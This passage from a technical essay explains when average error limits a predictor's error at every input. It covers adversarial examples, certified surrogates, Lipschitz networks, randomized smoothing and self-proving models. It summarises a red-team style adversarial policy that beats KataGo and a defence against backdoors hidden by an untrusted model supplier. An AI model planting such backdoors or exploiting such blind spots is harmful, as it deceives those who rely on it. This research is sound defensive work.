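The network is right everywhere only if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet more than 60% of its coefficients were outside this range. At a random point on the inner sphere, each z² is about 1/500, so the high and low coefficients cancel and the sum of the αz² terms is close to the average coefficient. An attacker prevents this cancellation by moving the point towards directions with coefficients above 1.

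With unlimited fresh training points, the same network got every coefficient right. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a solution with no mistakes and continued training. The average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find mistakes again.

### Why a tiny error set lies near most points

Suppose mistakes cover a fraction μ of the inner sphere's area. They are farthest from other points, on average, when they form a cap, which contains all points whose first coordinate exceeds some height h. In three dimensions, the first coordinate of a random point is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. A cap with 1% of the area therefore begins at h = 0.98, and points on the equator are about 1.27 away from it.

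In n dimensions, the squares of the coordinates still add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size, and almost all of the area lies near the equator. The first coordinate is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n. The cap therefore begins at about

h = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For n = 500 and μ = 1%, h is about 0.10. A typical point lies near the equator, so it is only about 0.1 away from a mistake. Any other arrangement of the mistakes would bring them closer still. Mathematicians call this crowding of probability near the equator concentration of measure.

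On these spheres, lowering the error rate raises the limit on the average distance to the nearest error only slowly, from about 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million to about 0.4 at 10⁻²⁰. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were all close to this limit.

The limit doesn't apply to a predictor that makes no mistakes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies points on the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest number of examples. Nearly all pairs of random points on the inner sphere are about √2 apart, while pairs on the outer sphere are farther apart. Linking every pair of points at a distance of about √2 or less therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer points isolated.

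Real images are distributed differently from points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1% of MNIST digits and was 6.59 away from the digits on average. An ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had mistakes at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow mistakes about five times as far away as the network's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also says that concentration of measure alone is probably not enough to explain adversarial examples in practice.

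### Errors under random noise

Ford and colleagues applied the same geometry to real images by adding random noise to them. Noisy copies of an image spread out in every direction with a known density, even if the original images lie near a thin surface.

Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in each pixel value, and the boundary of the misclassified region is flat and lies at distance D from the image. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters. The share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong is then μ = Φ(−D/σ), so

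D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, D is about 0.23, whatever the number of dimensions. But the typical noisy copy is σ√n away from the original, which is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. So if one in a hundred random changes of size 5.54 causes a mistake, there must be another mistake more than 20 times closer to the original image.

The boundaries of neural networks aren't flat, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distances fairly well for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For example, one network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The network mistook another image, only 0.024 from the photograph, for a different animal.

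A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the boundary. If a network misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of noisy images, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest misclassified image is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1, keeping this median above 0.5 therefore requires an error rate in noise below about 3 in 10 million. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested had far higher error rates. One network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images, at σ = 0.15.

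This casts doubt on the first premise of the inference, that the average error is small. The average error was small on clean images, whose distribution has almost no density near the adversarial examples, but large on noisy images, whose distribution has some density there.

### Spread-out and concentrated data

Some theorems seem to show that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class takes up enough of a high-dimensional sphere, almost all of its points lie close to the classifier's boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. As Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, restate it for two classes, the share of one class that has an adversarial example within distance t is at least

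1 − αβ exp(−(n − 1)t²/2).

Here α is the highest density of the class, and β depends only on the dimension n. For n = 500 and t = 0.3, the exponential factor is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the share is close to 1 unless α is enormous, as it is when the class fills only a tiny part of the sphere. The formula can then give a negative lower bound on the share, which excludes no possible value.

Pal and colleagues prove that this concentration is also necessary. A point is safe only if it lies inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, at least a distance t from the edge. In high dimensions, trimming a layer of thickness t from a region removes nearly all of its volume. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions keeps about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume when its radius shrinks by 0.1. If a robust and accurate classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in such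 a tiny volume.

Concentration alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. If each class is concentrated on its own set, and these sets stay mostly apart even after expanding by 2t, then a robust classifier exists. It assigns every point within t of a class's set to that class. The proof gives no general method for finding this classifier from examples. Because people easily recognize slightly altered photographs, Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are concentrated in this way.

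This makes the density lower bound hard to rely on. If inputs fill a high-dimensional space fairly evenly, p_min can be positive, but even a low error rate leaves mistakes close to most inputs. If inputs are concentrated on thin, separate sets, a predictor can avoid those mistakes, but only smoothness can keep the error small just outside the sets.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarial training has improved a good deal since 2020 but is far from solving the problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 networks listed on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The networks date from 2018 to 2024. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Swin-L, one of the strongest networks, on 1,000 images.

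| Images | Largest change per value | Networks | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Most robust | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Mean of 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Mean of 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Mean of 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Even the best CIFAR-10 network has a mistake within the permitted distance of about a quarter of the test images. Smaller networks and training that uses less compute do worse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small network, the best result so far for a fast form of adversarial training. These results give upper limits on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a mistake. Certified defences instead prove that no mistake exists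 within the permitted distance.

Training for robustness also still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Where Bunzel could compare networks of exactly the same design, the adversarially trained ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues may be right that this trade-off isn't inherent, but training methods have not removed it.

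A network can also resist small changes to photographs and still misjudge images farther from them. Reznik and colleagues took four robust ImageNet networks and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two proposed classes. Each network matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because each choice matches exactly one of the two networks.

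The results for 17 other robust networks are more informative because those networks played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. People agreed often enough that the pictures had reasonably well-defined labels, which the networks often got wrong. Robust accuracy covers only small neighbourhoods of the test images, not the space between them.

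### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Adversarial inputs also cause failures in large language models, but the board game Go provides a cleaner test. Its best programs play far above human level, and an opponent can make only legal moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned mostly by playing against itself. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily defeat such opponents, which beat KataGo only because it blunders.

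Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was already in use: KataGo's developer was starting a small share of the practice games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The resulting networks defended well against the original opponent. But a retrained opponent still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. About 64 are enough for it to play above human level. Another opponent beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games, at 512 positions per move, with a trick unrelated to rings. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

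For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final network won nearly all its games against the earlier attackers when it could search enough positions. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended network, and it won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. The new attacker again used a ring, with a slightly different arrangement of stones. People find these variants about equally easy to counter, but KataGo's defence against one often failed against the next.

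The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and the ring attack beat that too, so the type of network is an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does and so rarely sees the positions the attack creates.

If they are right, the failure comes mainly from low input density. Self-play almost never produces these positions, so average performance in self-play hardly measures the error on them. Go positions have no natural distance like the one between images, so the results don't yield a Lipschitz constant. Still, the defences failed in a way that resembles a lack of smoothness, since correcting KataGo's evaluation of one ring did not correct it for very similar rings.

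## Cases where the assumptions hold or can be imposed

Many predictors in physics and engineering have only two or three inputs, such as a time and a position, and the developer can sample these evenly over a known box. Sampling them this way guarantees the density lower bound, and the dimension is low enough for the cone formula to give usable numbers. The developer then only has to check the smoothness of the error.

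### A worked certificate for a fluid surrogate

A surrogate is a fast predictor that stands in for a slow simulation. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, study a surrogate for Burgers' equation, a simple model of a moving fluid:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = (0.01/π) ∂²u/∂x².

The inputs are a time t between 0 and 1 and a position x between −1 and 1. The output is the velocity u, which equals −sin(πx) at t = 0. The surrogate has eight hidden layers of 20 units, took about 13 minutes to train, and has an average error of about 0.00061.

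The box has area 2, so evenly sampled inputs have density 1/2. For d = 2, the corner version of the cone formula, which covers every point of the box, becomes

η⁴ ≤ 48 L²ε²/π.

The constant L varies widely across the box. The fluid flows towards x = 0 from both sides and forms a front there, where the velocity has a slope of about 150. In the outer regions, where |x| is at least 1/2, the flow stretches the profile instead. If we ignore the small viscosity term on the right of the equation, the gradient of the true solution never exceeds π in these regions. If the network's gradient is also at most π there, L is at most 2π and the error is at most 0.12 at every point. Near the front, if the network's slope is also about 150, L can reach about 300 and the error bound rises to 0.85, which is almost no guarantee for a velocity that lies between −1 and 1.

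In two dimensions, measuring the error on a fine grid of test points gives a much tighter bound on the error at every point than the average error does. A grid of a million points over this box puts every input within 0.001 of a test point. In the outer regions, the error at any input can therefore exceed the largest error on the grid by at most 2π × 0.001, or about 0.006. With a third input and a box of volume 2, the same number of points would increase this margin to about 0.07. Each grid point needs a reference solution, which a numerical solver can compute for a small equation, with some error of its own.

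### Certifying the whole domain

Both calculations need a limit on the network's gradient that holds at every input. ∂-CROWN, a method developed by Eiras and colleagues, can supply one, but sampling can't. It extends CROWN, an earlier method for bounding a network's output over a box of inputs. CROWN replaces each curved activation function with two straight lines that lie above and below it over the range of values it can receive. It then works back from the output layer to the input to get two linear functions of the input that enclose the network's output. The largest value of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate. ∂-CROWN bounds the network's first and second derivatives in the same way.

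The limits are loose on a large box because one straight line fits a long stretch of curve badly. So the method splits the box repeatedly, each time choosing the piece with the widest gap between the certified limit and the largest sampled value.

Eiras and colleagues used it on physics-informed networks, whose training penalizes any failure to satisfy the equation. The residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation when the network's output replaces u, so an exact solution has a residual of zero everywhere. The table gives the largest squared residual for each of four networks, with two million splits each, and the computing times on a laptop.

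| Equation | Largest of 10,000 samples | Largest of 1,000,000 samples | Certified limit | Computing time | Average solution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 3 days | 0.00061 |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days | 0.0017 |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days | 0.0079 |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days | 0.099 |

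The diffusion–sorption network, which models pollutants in groundwater, has a narrow spike in its residual of the kind that random testing misses. The largest squared residual found was 0.0011 with ten thousand samples and 21.09 with a million. The certified limit is only about 1% higher than the second figure. Certification took 28 days, but the developer does it only once. The classical solver needs about a minute for each evaluation of this equation, so it could run roughly 40,000 times in those 28 days, while the network takes under three thousandths of a second per evaluation.

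These certificates limit the residual, and Eiras and colleagues give no formal link between the residual and the error e. For Burgers' equation, they compared networks saved at different stages of training and found that a larger maximum residual went with a larger maximum error. The residual can be much larger than the error, as in the Allen–Cahn network, which had a squared residual above 10 and an average error below 0.01.

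For ordinary differential equations, which have a single variable such as time, there is a standard link. Let the equation be du/dt = F(u), where F has Lipschitz constant K. If the network starts at the right value and its residual never exceeds δ, then its error at time t is at most

δ × (exp(Kt) − 1)/K.

With K = 1 and δ = 0.001, the error bound is 0.0017 at t = 1 but 22 at t = 10, so it is useful only over short times or for stable systems. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, derive a rigorous bound on the prediction error for equations of this type and test it on two small problems, one from control.

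*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) treats linear problems that a solver has already reduced to a finite system Au = b. If v is the list of values the network predicts, the residual is r = Av − b, and the error at grid point i is exactly g · r, where g solves Aᵀg = (1 at point i, 0 elsewhere). Once the residual is known, one extra linear solve gives the error at a chosen point. This error is relative to the solver's solution, and the difference between the solver's solution and the true solution must be bounded separately.

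### Networks that are Lipschitz by construction

A developer can also keep a network smooth during training, so that the layer product stays small. For an ordinary network this means capping the largest singular value of every weight matrix. The choice of optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, makes this easier or harder. Muon, a recent optimizer, produces updates whose largest singular value is at most the step size a. Combined with weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − λa at each step, this gives an automatic cap. The largest singular value w can grow only until growth and shrinkage balance:

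w = (1 − λa)w + a, so w = 1/λ.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies such caps together to get a Lipschitz bound that holds throughout training.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested several ways of capping the weights. They first trained two small networks on CIFAR-10 that had the same accuracy, about 45%, but Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. These bounds use root-mean-square distance. In Euclidean distance, with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, they are about 0.87 and 435. When 2,000 test images were altered to fool the networks, the accuracy of the network with the smaller bound fell much more slowly as the alterations grew. The results show that a network can have a much smaller bound without losing accuracy, although 45% is far below what good CIFAR-10 networks reach.

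Transformers also needed design changes. A standard transformer layer adds its output to its input, which can double the Lipschitz constant at every layer even if the layer never stretches distances. Newhouse and colleagues instead took a weighted average of the two, giving the output weight 1/N in a network of N layers. They also rescaled the dot products in self-attention so that the attention layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as its inputs have norm at most 1, and they removed the usual normalization layers.

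They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text, with different caps on the weights.

| Weight cap | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last network also trained on four times as much text as the baseline. With the tight cap, the model is only slightly more than half as accurate as the baseline. On the much easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a transformer with two million parameters reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

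### Why a huge bound need not mean a rough function

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is a product that assumes every layer stretches its input as much as it can and that these stretches all line up. Such a product can be enormous even for a function with a slope of 1, like the chain of fifty small networks described earlier.

Attention is steeper when its inputs are larger, so Newhouse and colleagues' calculation for self-attention also allows for the largest activations (the values inside the network) that could occur at each layer. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the network with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was only 160, far below that worst case. This suggests that the network's true constant is much smaller than the bound. But small activations on ordinary text don't limit the slope at every input, so a conversion from average error to pointwise error would still have to use 10²⁶⁴.

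Orthogonal matrices avoid the slack because they preserve every distance exactly. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build image classifiers almost entirely from them. Ordinary training steps would make a matrix no longer orthogonal, so they multiply it by a small rotation instead and correct the accumulated rounding error once per pass over the data. They also replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution within one channel preserves distances only if all it does is shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. Their networks therefore shift some channels by one pixel and use the orthogonal matrices for mixing.

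The resulting networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. If the sign of f(x) decides between two classes and f has Lipschitz constant K, no change to x smaller than |f(x)|/K can alter the decision. A network's certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and can certify in this way out to that radius. On ImageNet at radius 1, Hu and colleagues improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest network size.

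*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) reports recent designs for self-attention layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and studies which functions such networks can approximate. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes LipsFormer, an earlier design that replaces each part of a transformer with a Lipschitz counterpart. Newhouse and colleagues trained a version of LipsFormer for comparison. It reached 30.1% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 10¹³⁰.

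A Lipschitz bound is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the outputs. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 also divides its Lipschitz constant by 1,000 but changes none of its decisions. A tight cap on the constant also raises the average error if f* is too steep for the capped predictor to fit. This may partly explain the accuracy lost under the tight cap on internet text.

### Randomized smoothing

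Randomized smoothing turns any predictor with values between 0 and 1 into one with a known Lipschitz constant, without retraining it. The smoothed predictor is the average of f over noisy copies of the input:

f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + σZ) ],

where Z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers and σ is the width of the noise.

To find the slope of f_σ in some direction, we can move the bell curve of the noise instead of moving f. Differentiating the bell curve gives

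slope = (1/σ) × E[ f(x + σZ) × Z₁ ],

where Z₁ is the component of Z in that direction. Since f lies between 0 and 1, this is largest if f is 1 wherever Z₁ is positive and 0 elsewhere. The mean of the positive part of a standard normal number is 1/√(2π), so the Lipschitz constant of f_σ is at most

1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ.

For σ = 0.25 this is 1.6, in any number of dimensions. The original f can jump as often as it likes.

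Smoothing also changes which average error matters. Write f*_σ for the target averaged over the same noise. Then

f_σ(x) − f*(x) = E[ e(x + σZ) ] + ( f*_σ(x) − f*(x) ).

A mean is never larger in size than the root mean square, so

|f_σ(x) − f*(x)| ≤ √( E[ e(x + σZ)² ] ) + |f*_σ(x) − f*(x)|.

The first term is the average error over noisy copies of this input. It needs no smoothness assumption, because a narrow spike in e has little effect on the average. The second term is the bias from blurring the target.

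A developer is more likely to know ε_σ, the average error over noisy copies of all inputs. Let q be the density of these noisy inputs and φ the density of the noise around x. The mean of e around x is the integral of eφ, which we can write as the integral of (e√q)(φ/√q). By Cauchy–Schwarz it is at most ε_σ times the square root of the integral of φ²/q. Well inside a region where the inputs have a constant density p, q is close to p, and this gives

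|E[ e(x + σZ) ]| ≤ ε_σ / ( √p × (4πσ²)^(d/4) ).

With p = 1 and σ = 0.1, the factor multiplying ε_σ is about 2.8 in two dimensions, 4.7 in three and 180 in ten. Like the bound for adversarial training, this bound is proportional to the average error but grows exponentially with the dimension. It is a strong guarantee for a surrogate with two or three inputs.

More noise makes the predictor smoother but increases the bias, which depends on how much the target varies over a distance of about σ. For a target sin(ωx), smoothing multiplies the wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2). With σ = 0.1, a wave with ω = 5 loses 12% of its height, and one with ω = 50 almost disappears. If the target jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary, the bias at distance D from the boundary is Φ(−D/σ), which is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.023 at 2σ from it.

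### Certified accuracy for smoothed classifiers

For images, developers use smoothing to certify that a classification doesn't change near a test image. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies. If the winning class has probability p, then no change smaller than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.58. The Lipschitz constant alone would give 0.31, because it ignores the fact that a smoothed function between 0 and 1 has to flatten as it nears 1. The classifier has to estimate p by sampling, which limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies agree, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only 0.95.

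This certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is right, so researchers again report the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. Smoothing also needs a classifier that works on noisy images, so developers either train it on such images or first clean each image with a diffusion model. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that heavy noise causes the diffusion model to misestimate the amount of noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to handle this mismatch raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

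The best σ differs between images. A small σ suits images near a class boundary, and a large one can certify a wide neighbourhood around clearer images. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second network to set σ for each image. The certificate holds only where σ stays constant, so they smooth the second network too and use the smaller of the two certified radii. On CIFAR-10, this improved certified accuracy by 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75 over earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. It required about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

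*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for CIFAR-10. Here the radius limits the sum of the changes to all 3,072 values, and both methods use uniform noise.

| Radius (sum of changes) | Earlier smoothing with noisy training | Laplace-bridged smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.0 | 59.4% | 85.0% |
| 2.0 | 43.7% | 82.7% |
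| 3.0 | 29.2% | 81.0% |

The new method is nearly ten times faster because it replaces most of the voting with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. But a vote count is valid for any network, whereas this calculation relies on the linear approximation, so the two columns don't offer quite the same guarantee. The radii are also small compared with the usual attack on CIFAR-10, which can make a total change of 96.

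### Correcting errors with random queries

Smoothing fails if the predictor is wrong throughout the neighbourhood of x, because it is then wrong on all the noisy copies. Some targets have an algebraic structure that lets us compute the answer at x from answers at inputs far from x. This method, called random self-reduction, does not require smoothness.

Suppose each input is a list of n whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, where q is prime, and the target is a linear function modulo q:

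f*(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n (mod q).

For any input u, f*(x) = f*(x + u) − f*(u). Suppose the predictor f is right on 99% of inputs and wrong on the rest, in any pattern. We can estimate f*(x) by choosing u uniformly at random and computing f(x + u) − f(u). Both u and x + u are uniformly distributed, however unusual x is, so each query has at most a 1% chance of hitting an error, and the result is right with probability at least 98%. If we repeat this with 15 independent choices of u and take the most common result, it can be wrong only if at least eight attempts fail, which has a probability below 2 in ten billion.

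With 30 queries, a developer who knows that the target is linear can turn an average error rate of 1% into a negligible error rate at every input, whatever the dimension. The developer doesn't need to know the coefficients. The same idea works for polynomials of degree k, with k + 1 random points on a line through x.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this technique to machine learning. In its setting, a customer such as a tax authority buys a fraud detector from an untrusted supplier. The detector does well on average, but the supplier may have hidden a backdoor, so that a small change to the address on a tax form, for example, makes any filing pass as honest. Earlier work proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions. Random queries can remove their effect without detecting them, because the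 supplier can't corrupt many typical inputs without lowering the average accuracy, which the customer can measure.

The simple version fails for real-valued inputs in a bounded region. If u is a random point in the region, x − u isn't uniformly distributed and may lie outside it. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through x, each uniformly distributed on its own. They draw the first point at random, which fixes the line from x through that point to the edge of the region. They then choose the second point on this line so that it lies within a fraction s of the way from x to the edge with probability sⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions. Choosing it uniformly along the line would put it near x too often, because most of the volume in n dimensions is far from x.

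Let t₁ and t₂ be the fractions of the way to the edge at which the two points x₁ and x₂ lie. If the target is linear, then

f*(x) = ( t₂ f*(x₁) − t₁ f*(x₂) ) / (t₂ − t₁).

Replacing f* with f carries over any small errors in f. If these are at most δ at both points, the result is off by at most

δ (t₁ + t₂) / |t₂ − t₁|.

For n = 100, both points usually lie very close to the edge. With t₁ = 0.99 and t₂ = 0.997, the error grows by a factor of about 280. Goldwasser and colleagues repeat the process and take the median, which discards the attempts that hit a large error. They prove that if f is within δ/(20n) of the linear function on most inputs, the corrected answer is within δ at every input, except with negligible probability. For n = 10, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 at every input requires f to be within 0.0005 of the linear function on most inputs. The number of queries doesn't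 depend on n. If the noise in the true outputs is independent and harmless, a refined version that also uses some labelled examples reduces the growth factor from order n to order n^0.9.

A factor of 20n is much better than the Lipschitz bound, which would require ε to shrink exponentially with n. The 20n bound also applies to any predictor, including one an attacker designed, because the assumption concerns only the target.

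For polynomials of degree k in n dimensions, the error grows by a factor of order (nk²)^k. Ignoring constants, this factor is 1,600 for quadratics in ten dimensions and about 10¹² for polynomials of degree 5. Goldwasser and colleagues show that growth of this general kind is unavoidable in a closely related problem. They also rebuild a clean version of the whole function for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

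Few practical targets are known to have such a structure. A fraud detector's target, for instance, is unlikely to be close to a low-degree polynomial in the entries on a tax form. Goldwasser and colleagues say they have no general description of the targets for which the approach works, and they call their results preliminary evidence that it could help with real systems.

### Predictors that prove each answer

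A user can avoid assumptions about the error altogether if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier, a short program that people have written and analysed. The proof may be a single message or a series of replies to the verifier's questions. The verifier must have two properties:

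- Completeness: for every input, some prover can convince the verifier of the right answer.
- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above a small number s.

Soundness holds at each input separately and doesn't depend on the model, its training or the input distribution. If the verifier accepts, the user can trust the answer to that question.

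Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The proof consists of two whole numbers, here −1 and 3, for which

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both inputs also divides the left side, which equals 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A false claim of 12 fails because 12 doesn't divide 30, and a false claim of 3 fails because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. No false claim can pass, so s is zero.

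They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generated its own proofs and learned from those that the verifier accepted. Adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the usual method for finding the greatest common divisor, helped most. The resulting model also proved answers that needed more steps than its training examples did.

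The first model is right most often, but nobody can tell which 0.2% of its answers are wrong. With the last model, the user knows that the 96.0% of answers with accepted proofs are right. The other 4% have no guarantee, although about two-thirds of them are also correct. The 96.0% is still an average over inputs, and the model can succeed in proving its answers much less often on unusual ones. When it fails, the user is left without a verified answer but isn't led to accept a false one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also separates accepting false claims from verifying true ones, in conversations where a person is the verifier. Unlike the verifier in the classical theory, a person may make mistakes in checking.

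In principle, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. In practice, someone has to define the right answer precisely and write a verifier for it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out this dependence on hand-written verifiers and studies learned ones instead, but a learned verifier may itself be wrong on some inputs. Amit and colleagues' method also requires a separate model for each task.

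## Predictors that answer questions in natural language

Smoothness and ball mass both depend on a distance between inputs. Images and physical measurements are lists of numbers, which have natural distances, but there is no natural distance between questions in natural language. Some questions with opposite answers are very close together under the distances that are easy to compute.

### Distances between questions

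Edit distance counts the characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. "Is 7,919 a prime number?" and "Is 7,917 a prime number?" are one edit apart, but 7,919 is prime and 7,917 is 3 × 2,639. A single edit can therefore change the target by 1, the most a probability can change. Adding "not" to a statement takes four edits and changes its probability from r to 1 − r.

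If a predictor follows all these jumps, they cancel in e = f − f* and the error function is smooth. But assuming that it follows them all is close to assuming what the bound was meant to prove. If e can change by 1 per edit, the half-height argument covers only inputs within half an edit of x₀, and the only such input is x₀ itself. The bound is then no better than the finite-domain bound, which gives no useful limit on the error for a question that people almost never ask.

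Embedding distance has a similar problem. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers and places texts on similar subjects close together. The two questions about prime numbers have the same subject and nearly the same words. If their embeddings are 0.1 apart, the target has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10 under this distance.

We could choose a distance that makes the target smooth, such as the difference between the right answers to two questions. Any two questions with the same right answer are then at distance zero, so the predictor has a finite Lipschitz constant under this distance only if it always gives both the same answer. No developer could check this without already having the right answers.

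Grouping questions by meaning is more practical. Let G be a set of wordings of one question, so that the target is the same for all of them, and suppose the predictor's answers within G differ by at most δ. If the error at one wording is η, it is at least η − δ at all the others, and therefore

|e(x)| ≤ ε/√P(G) + δ, for every x in G.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and a question has a thousand wordings, each of which makes up one in a million queries. The finite-domain bound for a single wording is 10, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. All the wordings together have probability 0.001, so with δ = 0.05 the bound for the group is about 0.37. If ε is 0.001, the group's bound falls to about 0.08. Most questions are much rarer than this, even counting all their wordings.

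### A thousand random bits

Even a target without jumps would leave the problem of dimension. Suppose each input is a string of 1,000 bits, all strings are equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. The number of strings within k flips of a given one, for k up to n/2, is at most 2^(nH(k/n)), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(0.1) is about 0.469, so at most about 2⁴⁶⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings lie within 100 flips of x₀. A random string is one of these with probability at most about 2⁻⁵³¹.

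Suppose the error is 1 at x₀ and falls by 0.01 with each flip until it reaches zero. No single flip changes the error by more than 0.01, yet the predictor is completely wrong at x₀. The mean squared error is at most 2⁻⁵³¹, so ε is at most about 10⁻⁸⁰.

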